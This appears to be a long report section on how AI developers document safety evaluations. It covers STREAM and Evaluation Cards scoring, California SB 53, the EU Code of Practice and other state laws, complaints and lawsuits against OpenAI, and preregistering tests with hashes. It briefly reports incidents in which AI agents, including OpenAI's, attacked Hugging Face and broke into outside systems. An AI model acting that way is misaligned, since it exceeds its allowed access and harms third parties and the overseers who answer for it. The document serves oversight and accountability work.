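Checking only whether a document has a safety section is a crude way to score it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often contain only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how anyone tested it.

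STREAM guards against this by using concrete questions that a developer can't answer with a general warning. For instance, graders check whether a report gives the question writers' experience and says whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether it describes how the developer built the test.

A developer can satisfy reporting standards with a weak test. STREAM measures only reporting, so a report can comply with it even if the evaluations are "highly flawed", and STREAM warns against using its scores to judge whether a model is safe. Suppose one developer gives a full account of 40 easy multiple-choice questions, while another runs a six-month laboratory trial and summarizes it in two sentences. The first will score far higher, although the second has much better evidence about the danger.

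Rewarding a full account of a bad test is still reasonable, because the account lets readers discover that the test is bad. OpenAI's account of its older protein test, for example, let readers see that Astra's score of zero was a poor measure of its ability. If OpenAI had published only the score and the threshold, the result would have looked reassuring.

A well-documented benchmark can also have poorly documented results. MMLU-Pro, the benchmark in the Llama example, has entries in 26 of the 28 fields in *Evaluation Cards*, but 4,975 of the 5,079 results reported for it lack at least one of the basic settings, which makes those scores harder to check.

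*Evaluation Cards* warns that developers could use its scores for safetywashing by presenting a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. It explicitly distinguishes a complete report from a good evaluation and avoids letter grades and pass marks, but concedes that this can't fully prevent the misreading. This response is only partly convincing, because the tool still gives each benchmark a completeness score between 0 and 1, which a developer could easily quote in an announcement.

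Tests that a developer never mentions are a harder problem. In the ten-test example, the developer could get full marks for documenting its five reassuring tests. If it then disclosed tests 6 and 7 in a few lines each and earned a quarter of the points for each, its average would fall from 100% to 79%. Ranking developers by that average would penalize this one for revealing its two most alarming results.

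STREAM addresses part of this problem. To get full credit on one criterion, a report must describe other important evidence behind its conclusion. The sample text mentions 12 threat scenarios that an imaginary developer tested but couldn't report in detail. But the developer decides which evidence is important. STREAM also acknowledges that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has ignored a criterion that applies only in some cases.

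A future version could require the developer to state how many evaluations it ran and how many it reported for each risk area. In the example, the developer would have to write that it ran eight and reported five. It could falsely write that it ran only five, but an auditor or employee could then disprove this from the company's records.

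## What laws require evaluation reports to contain

STREAM has no legal force, so a developer that ignores it risks only criticism. Since 2025, laws in Europe and the United States have required developers of the most capable AI models to report on their safety tests. California requires a public summary. The European Union's system calls for much more detail, but most of it goes to regulators.

### California's transparency report

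California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed from their report, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as "a very light-touch approach".

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, such a developer must publish a transparency report with these items, none of which concern safety tests: the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions, the developer's website and a way to contact it.

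A "large" frontier developer, which had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, must also include summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

A system card that includes this information satisfies the requirement. The law doesn't require developers to report the number of tests, the model snapshot, elicitation details, margins of error or human scores for comparison. A developer could probably comply with a two-page report that would score close to zero under STREAM.

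The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the requirement further. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The contribution must come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Tests of whether a model helps human hackers or encourages self-harm could therefore fall outside the requirement, which would leave developers free to choose whether to publish the results.

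The law is stricter about timing than the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024. A developer releases a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless that use is mainly for development or evaluation. Labeling the model "preview" or "experimental" doesn't exempt it. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would be hard to defend today if the model was above the computing threshold. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the model's release in July 2026. If that model was above the threshold and SpaceXAI hadn't published the required summaries elsewhere, the company was in breach for those six days.

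"Substantially modified" versions also need a report. The developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so it has a lot of influence over whether a stronger reasoning mode or a minor update needs new documentation.

When a large developer uses a model only internally, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't request them.

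### Redactions and misleading statements

SB 53 lets developers make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

This rule makes the difference between redaction and omission a legal one. A developer that redacts a required test result has to say so and explain why. But the rule covers only documents a developer publishes to comply with the law. It wouldn't apply to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for instance, because METR published it.

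The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An honest mistake in a risk report, such as Anthropic's failure to consider its human feedback platforms in February, would probably qualify for the exemption if the company didn't know about the mistake and had made reasonable checks.

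A large developer that publishes a deficient report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million in the bill's final amendments. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish reports, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

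### The European Union's Model Report

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and that the European Commission can designate models below it. Developers of these models must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and give it to regulators on request.

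A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a Model Report containing:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- how they ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities, with comparisons to human scores where these apply
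- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- what access and resources evaluators had, inside and outside the company
- available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification if none took part
- why the developer considers the risk acceptable, and what would undermine that conclusion.

The list covers the most important omissions that Reed and colleagues found in the spring 2025 reports. Random sampling also makes it harder for a developer to show only reassuring examples.

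The developer sends the report to the AI Office, part of the Commission, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. It may take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. It can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it to. It must update the report when it has reason to think the report's safety conclusion no longer holds and, for its most capable models, generally at least every six months.

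The public gets much less, because developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), rightly contrasts California's public reporting with the EU's disclosure to regulators. But a regulator reading a full Model Report can notice a selective result far more easily than a member of the public reading California's summary.

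These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, far more than California's penalty. Developers that don't sign the Code, as Meta declined to do in 2025, still have to comply with the Act but can show compliance in other ways.

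### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The act originally differed markedly from SB 53, but IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it "neatly into alignment". *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as "minor but meaningful". One is that the penalty for a repeat violation in New York can reach $3 million.

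Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) reports that no other American jurisdiction required this at the time. An auditor can compare a published report with a company's internal records, which readers can't do. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework may never look for tests the framework doesn't cover.

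The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws but has not overridden these three. After Congress failed to pass a moratorium, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 under which states could lose federal funding. Dunne credits the order with rolling back or narrowing laws in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, but not those in California, New York or Illinois. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would turn the three states' approach into federal law. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, still described a federal challenge to some state AI laws as possible.

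SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets developers follow an approved federal standard instead of California's rules, but only for reporting safety incidents. Without an overriding federal law, a developer following that standard would still have to produce the transparency report California requires.

### A California bill to put evaluators inside companies

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, to strengthen SB 53. The bill may change. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to the largest developers, defined as those that spend over $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

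Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as Europe's, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. He strongly supports the bill but expects its technical problems to need fixing. The California Department of Justice co-sponsors the bill.

The bill responds partly to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents did. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although other parts of the definition could apply. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,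 *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### One omitted test under each law

The enacted laws compare as follows. The European column describes a developer that has signed the Code.

| Question | EU Model Report | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover every evaluation? | All relevant results | Summaries of assessments under the developer's framework | Broadly like California |
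| Must it give test settings? | Yes | No | Broadly like California |
| Must it include null results, where a test found nothing alarming? | Yes, if relevant | Only as part of a summary | Broadly like California |
| Who reads it? | AI Office, with a limited public summary | The public | The public, plus an independent auditor in Illinois |
| When is it due? | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | By release | Broadly like California |

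Suppose test 6, one of the two alarming tests left out of the card in the ten-test example, measured how much a model helps with biological weapons.

Under the European Code, the result belongs in the Model Report because it is relevant to a systemic risk, whether or not the test was part of the original plan. The developer would also have to describe the test's settings and provide at least five random samples. But the public might never hear of the test, and if the developer broke the rules by leaving it out, the AI Office would have no obvious way to notice. Test 8 is a harder case because its grading software failed. The Code requires results, and a developer could argue that a broken test didn't produce any.

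In California, whether the developer can leave out test 6 depends largely on its framework. If the framework calls for the test, leaving it out of the summary is hard to defend. If staff ran it as an experiment outside the framework, the developer may not have to summarize it. The ban on misleading statements could still apply if the developer wrote that "our testing found no cause for concern". If it instead wrote that "the five tests below found no cause for concern", the statement would be literally true, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that it misled people anyway. The developer could reply that it reasonably believed test 6 was faulty.

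New York's law would probably lead to a similar argument. In Illinois, the auditor might find test 6 in the company's records. Under AB 1, an evaluator inside the company might know about the test before anyone decided whether to publish it.

An employee covered by SB 53's whistleblower protections could also report the omission to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. A vague reporting requirement weakens this protection because employees will find it harder to tell whether leaving out test 6 was a violation.

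### Complaints and lawsuits

The most relevant complaint so far concerns OpenAI. In May 2026, the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for cyber offense, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving it a risk tier from one to three in each category.

In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that an analysis by The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of the law. The group said OpenAI had released the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier in any category. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched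 specific legal requirements.

OpenAI's reply is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because its cards report detailed assessments of both. OpenAI could argue that a finding of "Critical" gives readers at least as much information as a tier would. The reply is weaker for loss of control, which The Midas Project says OpenAI doesn't assess as a category under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did publish some related evidence, though, such as its simulation of Astra on internal coding tasks.

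Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. Under SB 53, OpenAI should have summarized the results if it assigned the tiers, and it may have failed to follow its own framework if it didn't. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so the maximum penalty could be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does. The Midas Project's analysis is an allegation, and the group can't sue for these penalties.

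The law also makes the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex more significant, because OpenAI released the model a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company is treating the model as High in cyberattack ability as a precaution, but has no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. If OpenAI was relying on its Preparedness Framework under SB 53 at the time, the dispute is about whether OpenAI broke the law. A court might have to decide whether treating a model as High triggers the same obligations as finding that it is High.

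California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over a different matter. He had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served the company with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control, and that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

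The case could affect how developers describe their testing, although it isn't about a test missing from a system card. If a court finds that general assurances about safe testing were misleading, using similar phrases in a card will become riskier. The complaint also illustrates that a requirement to keep unredacted records helps only if investigators can get them. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are the state's allegations, and OpenAI hasn't lost the case.

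Private groups have also sued. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy organizations ask a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. They rely on the unfair competition law, which allows parties other than the attorney general to sue, unlike SB 53's penalty clause. The complaint's introduction also focuses on AI agents that broke into outside systems.

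### Should the law fix what a report contains?

California lets developers decide what to assess and then holds them to what they chose. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the state's bill didn't set "any particular standards" for safety plans. Lawmakers or regulators could instead list the tests and details that every report must include.

Requiring every report to cover the same things would make reports easier to compare. If every developer had to report the same biology test with the same settings, readers could compare the scores directly and easily notice a missing one. Specific requirements also make violations easier to prove. The Midas Project could make a precise complaint because OpenAI had promised four categories and three tiers, and would have struggled to do so if OpenAI had promised only to "consider relevant risks".

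That example also shows a weakness in California's approach. A developer that makes detailed promises gives critics and prosecutors more to use against it, so a vague framework is the safest legally. A fixed minimum would reduce this incentive because developers could not avoid it by writing a vague framework.

The best argument against fixing the contents of reports in law is that tests go out of date quickly. SB 53 took effect almost a year after it was introduced. If it had required results from Cybench, developers would soon have had to report scores at or near 100% on a test they had good reason to retire. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective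 policies. It favors letting companies design their own practices while government bodies verify their claims.

This is a good reason not to name particular benchmarks in a statute, but it doesn't apply to all required content. Even when today's benchmarks are obsolete, readers will still want to know the number of tests run, the model snapshot, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals. The European Code takes roughly this approach by specifying what developers must disclose about a test without choosing the test. Regulators could also keep a list of recommended tests outside the law and revise it every few months.

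Mandatory items can encourage boilerplate. A developer could satisfy California's requirement on outside evaluators by writing that "third parties were involved in a limited capacity". That sentence would be inadequate if the law required the evaluators' names, dates, access and payment. Lawyers can eventually turn any requirement into standard wording, but this is much harder when the law requires a number or a random sample.

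Cost is a weaker objection to reporting requirements when the developer has already run the test. Adding the test's settings and five sample answers to a report takes little work compared with running a dangerous capability evaluation. The strictest American rules also apply only to large companies. The objection is stronger if a law requires new uplift trials, which may need dozens of participants and months of laboratory time.

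The most serious worry is that developers will run fewer tests if they have to publish every result. Suppose an optional test has a 20% chance of an alarming result. Publishing that result would cost the developer $50 million in delays and lost sales, while publishing a good one would earn it $5 million. The developer would lose an average of $6 million by running the test (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 50 = −6), so it has a financial reason not to. If only a regulator sees the result, and an alarming one costs $10 million while a good one still earns $5 million, the developer would gain an average of $2 million (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2).

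The figures are invented, and they omit how a developer benefits from learning about a danger before release. But they suggest why a law that requires full disclosure should also require a minimum amount of testing. Otherwise, the developers that test most thoroughly will have the most bad results to publish. Sending the full results to a regulator and a summary to the public, as the European Code does, also reduces the incentive to avoid tests, but readers then have to trust the regulator to notice what the summary omits.

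## Registering evaluations before they are run

A regulator can't ask for the results of a test it doesn't know about. Registration addresses this by having the developer record each planned test and its analysis, with a time stamp, before running the test. When the developer publishes the system card, it marks every entry as reported, changed, abandoned or withheld. Medical researchers already register trials in advance, and Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that the registry ClinicalTrials.gov holds over half a million entries.

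### Twenty planned tests

Suppose a developer registers 20 tests. It reports results for 14, three of which it graded with a different method than planned. It never runs another four, and it runs the last two but doesn't report the results.

| Final status | Tests | What a reader of the card alone learns | What the register adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as planned | 11 | The results | Confirmation that the plan came first |
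| Reported with changes | 3 | The results | What changed, and why |
| Abandoned | 4 | Nothing | The purpose of each test and the reason for dropping it |
| Withheld | 2 | Nothing | The purpose of each test and the reason for withholding the result |

A reader of the card alone sees 14 results and has no reason to ask about others. With the register, the reader also knows that 20 tests were planned and 16 were run, and can ask about the two specific results missing from the card. The reader still doesn't know whether those results were alarming. They may have been left out because the grading software failed or because the details are too dangerous to publish.

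The final statuses matter as much as the original list. A reader with only the list would see six tests without results and have to guess which ones the developer ran but did not report. Under the earlier model of disclosure, readers who think developers run 90% of such tests should suspect that 68% of the missing results were withheld, or about four of the six. The true number is two, so the developer benefits from explaining that it never ran the other four.

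A dishonest developer could mark the two withheld tests as abandoned. But that would be a false statement, which computer logs, invoices or an employee could disprove.

### PREP-Eval's six phases

The most detailed protocol for registering AI evaluations comes from Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*. They complain that system cards from the largest developers don't reveal whether the model also took benchmarks that went unreported. Their protocol has six phases:

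1. Goals and objectives: the evaluators state what the test is for and what would count as success.
2. Evaluation design: they choose a method, justify it and specify the analysis.
3. Project plan: they set out the timeline and resources, then submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository.
4. Data collection: they run pilots, fix problems and carry out the full test.
5. Data analysis: they do the planned analysis, estimate its uncertainty and look into odd results.
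6. Conclusions and review: they write a final report and file it alongside the original plan.

In the last phase, evaluators must document every deviation from the plan, and any deviation is acceptable if they explain it clearly. This flexibility makes the protocol practical, because pilots often reveal faulty questions. But a developer can usually find a plausible explanation for a convenient change. A stricter rule would also require evaluators to report the score under the original plan, so that readers could see how much the change affected the result.

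The registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and doubt that it covers everything a big laboratory does for a frontier model. It also suits uplift trials less well, because they measure people as much as the model. The protocol registers one evaluation project at a time, so a developer could follow it perfectly for 14 of 20 tests and never register the other six. Exposing such omissions also requires a complete list of the developer's tests.

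Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute already registers its evaluation plans, partly to speed up its work while maintaining quality.

The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* has two rounds of registration. The first comes before anyone builds the evaluation and covers what it will measure and how its designers will choose tasks. The second comes before anyone runs it and covers the hypotheses, methods, decision criteria and expected performance. Evaluators would also say whether they had tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and how they deal with the "file-drawer" risk that evaluations with unwelcome results never get published. The checklist is a draft for expert review, and completing it is voluntary.

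### Sealing a secret plan with a hash

The same checklist suggests publishing the hash of a registration that has to stay private. The developer writes its plan and posts the plan's hash somewhere with a reliable date. When the developer later releases the plan, anyone can check the file against the hash.

The developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who had narrowed the plan down to a thousand possible sentences could hash them all and look for a match. It's also better to hash the plan for each test separately. If the developer published 20 hashes before the tests and released 14 files with the system card, outsiders would know that six files had not been released.

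A matching hash proves that this exact file existed by the recorded date, provided the hash function is sound and the date is honest. It leaves several things unproved:

- The plan may be incomplete, because the developer never hashed some tests.
- The developer may have run the tests before writing the plan.
- It may have ignored the plan afterward.
- It may have hashed several plans, with thresholds of 40%, 50% and 60%, and released only the convenient one.
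- It may never release the file, or may say that it has lost it.

An official list of every hash, with a deadline for the developer to reveal the content behind each one, would deal with the last two problems. Dealing with the others requires access to the developer's records.

### A plan for a model that doesn't exist yet

One way to rule out earlier runs completely is to register a test for a model that nobody has built or released. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried this for a different group, researchers who use language models to label data. These researchers can reword the instructions and adjust the settings until the model gives the desired answer. Ordinary registration doesn't prevent this because they can try the model before registering. Under the paper's protocol, researchers register the full procedure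 and a rule for choosing a future model, then run the study on the first eligible model released.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, though presumably it had written none. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. They counted a false effect if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

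The study first ran 11 configurations (combinations of instructions and settings) on 14 existing models. The procedure was registered on March 25, 2026, and later applied to six new models. The first of these, Grok 4.20, was the official test. Seven configurations had produced a false effect on the model released just before registration, and six of the seven did not produce one on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, a false effect found on one model disappeared on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%).

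Chance could explain much of the diary result. A model that picked days by coin toss would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false effects would disappear on the next run. That is close to the 72.7% in the study. A fresh run is supposed to remove results that someone selected for their luck, so this doesn't undermine the protocol. But the study provides little evidence that misleading instructions for the diary task stop working on the next model.

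The study also illustrates why registered plans are useful. The seven configurations come from GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose that they added it for completeness because it came out shortly before they registered. A reader can repeat the count from their published scores using the previous model, GPT 5.3, which had five false effects. None of the five carried over to Grok 4.20, so the addition made the result look slightly worse.

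Waiting for a newer model wouldn't have been enough alone, because four of the six later models still produced a false effect under at least one configuration. A researcher free to try different configurations could have found it. The wait was short, with a median of about ten days.

The design transfers only partly to developers testing their own models. An academic can't get the next model before its release, but its developer may have it for months and can run a test on one snapshot after another. A plan registered a week before launch would therefore offer much weaker protection. To match the study's protection, a developer would have to register before the first snapshot existed. Even then, the developer could train the model on material that affects the score.

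Outside evaluators are in a situation closer to the academics'. METR could have registered its plan for Claude Opus 5.5 before its ten business days of access began. But the study examined only the choice of instructions and settings, so it provides no evidence on whether registration would stop a developer from dropping a whole test.

### Proposals for researchers and for developers

Much of the writing on registration concerns AI research in general. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call for it so that policymakers can rely on the findings. They note that AI publishing venues don't require registration, and that a mandate would need the agreement of those venues and their reviewers. Vaccaro offers a template for experiments on how AI agents behave, and asks conferences, journals and funders to encourage or require registration. These bodies can refuse a paper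 or a grant, but developers publish system cards on their own websites without needing outside approval.

Other proposals apply more directly to frontier AI. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the failure rates a test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. It sets the deployment decision as the deadline, by which time a developer might already have seen some results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before frontier training runs. Regulators might later require a safety assessment at that stage, which would probably include evaluation plans. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have high-risk organizations register research plans with a verification authority, mainly to prevent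 accidental restricted research.

| Proposal | Whom it concerns | Who would see the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro | Researchers studying AI agents | The public |
| Thomas and colleagues | Researchers using models to label data | Readers of the study |
| Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams | AI researchers generally | The public |
| *PREP-Eval* | Any evaluator, especially smaller teams | The public or selected reviewers |
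| *Evaluation Cards* checklist | Anyone who builds or runs an evaluation | The public, or a hash if the plan is secret |
| *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* | Red-teamers testing models before deployment | The public |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation* | Frontier developers | The government |
| *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* | High-risk AI organizations | A verification authority |

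A complete register for frontier developers would combine the time-stamped plans of the research proposals with the legal force of the government ones.

### The case for making it compulsory

The argument for a compulsory register depends on these premises:

1. Readers can't tell a test that nobody ran from a result that the developer withheld.
2. Developers can gain by leaving out bad results, and honest staff may also treat unwelcome results as faulty.
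3. A list made before the results exist is a record of which tests the developer thought were worth running.
4. If registration were voluntary, developers could leave out the tests they expected to go badly.
5. Someone can check the register against the developer's records.
6. The benefits are worth the cost.

The cases in earlier sections make the first two hard to dispute. The third is true only if the evaluation is registered before it is run. According to Vaccaro, registered studies in other fields tend to have smaller effects and more null results, which is some evidence that registration changes what people report. But careful researchers may be the most likely to register, which could also explain the difference.

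The preregistration field is blank for all 635 benchmarks in *Evaluation Cards*, which suggests that few evaluators will register voluntarily. Registering adds little work to an uplift trial, which needs a written plan anyway, and mostly involves doing paperwork earlier. However, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite researchers who found that registration added stress and lengthened projects, though they still recommended it.

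The fifth premise is the weakest, because a register without inspections would rely on the developer to list every test. An outside auditor or an embedded evaluator could compare the entries with the logs of the computers that ran the tests, but few developers face such a check today. A compulsory register is therefore much more useful if an inspector checks it.

### Exploration, speed and evasion

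Good testers follow up surprising results, and registration allows this even though nobody can register them beforehand. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators only to show which decisions they made in advance, though they concede that their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory work. A developer can register a red-team exercise's testers, hours, access and definition of success without specifying the attacks. Alarming results from unplanned tests are harder to handle, so the register needs a second list, where the developer enters unplanned tests within a few days of running them.

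Models also change quickly, so a test plan may be useless within two months. Vaccaro suggests registering the rules for changing a test. For example, if a pilot model scores above 90%, the evaluators switch to harder questions from a backup set. Developers repeat most of their tests with each new model, so one standing entry could cover those tests. The developer would then register only additions, changes and removals. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why CyScenarioBench was apparently missing from its September card.

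Vaccaro argues that registration is more necessary when experiments are cheap to run, because anyone can keep trying until something works. This is a reply to some economists' argument that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. One simulation tested whether language models' estimates drift toward a number they have just seen, and 2,430 versions of the same experiment gave results from strongly positive to strongly negative. A single registry entry can cover all of these versions by listing the models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the scores. The developer then reports the whole set, and software can count the runs.

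Secret tests can have public entries too. An entry could contain only a title as vague as "biological weapons, test 3" and a hash of the full plan, while a regulator receives a copy of the plan it can read.

Trivial entries are a more serious threat. In the example, the developer withheld two of the 16 results it had, or 12.5%. If it also registered, ran and reported 200 easy tests, the share withheld would fall to 0.9%. Entries can also be so vague that almost any test would satisfy them. A regulator could require separate counts for each risk area and a threshold for each main test. It could also ask the developer to name in advance the few tests that will determine whether the model is safe to release.

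The most direct way to cheat is to run a test first and register it only if the result is good. Vaccaro's template makes this riskier by requiring researchers to declare that data collection hasn't begun and to describe their pilot runs. Carro and colleagues hope that feedback on a public plan will discourage such cheating, since a reviewer might require changes that a finished test can't include. For developers, registering before training would be a much stronger safeguard, because there would be no model to test yet. An inspector could also compare the registration date with the date of the first run in the logs.

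*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, in discussing restricted research, that if registration is mandatory, bypassing it is a violation in itself, so the authorities don't have to prove what the organization intended. The same would apply to evaluations, and a developer with an unregistered test in its logs would have to explain it whatever the score.

Like a duty to publish every result, a compulsory register could discourage testing, so it would also need a minimum list of tests.

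### Who should see the register

| Type of register | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public from the start | Anyone can notice a missing result | Plans may help attackers or competitors, or let developers train models for the test |
| Regulator only | The developer can register secret tests in full | The public depends on the regulator to notice gaps and act |
| Delayed publication | Outsiders can eventually check the whole plan | People may have used the model for months before they learn of a gap |

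A public register suits ordinary benchmarks and tests whose methods are already known. For weapons tests, a regulator-only register would be safer, but it would give readers of the system card no more information than they have now. Delayed publication has a precedent in research. Thomas and colleagues note that the Open Science Framework, a research registry, requires registrations to become public after an embargo, which makes it harder for researchers to register many plans secretly and mention only the successful one.

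A developer could combine the three. Before testing, it would publish the number of planned tests in each risk area and a hash of each plan, and give the regulator the full plans. With the system card, it would publish the final status of all 20 tests. A year later, it would release the remaining plans, except for details the regulator agreed were still dangerous. Readers would learn on release day that two results had been withheld, and could ask about them before relying on the model.
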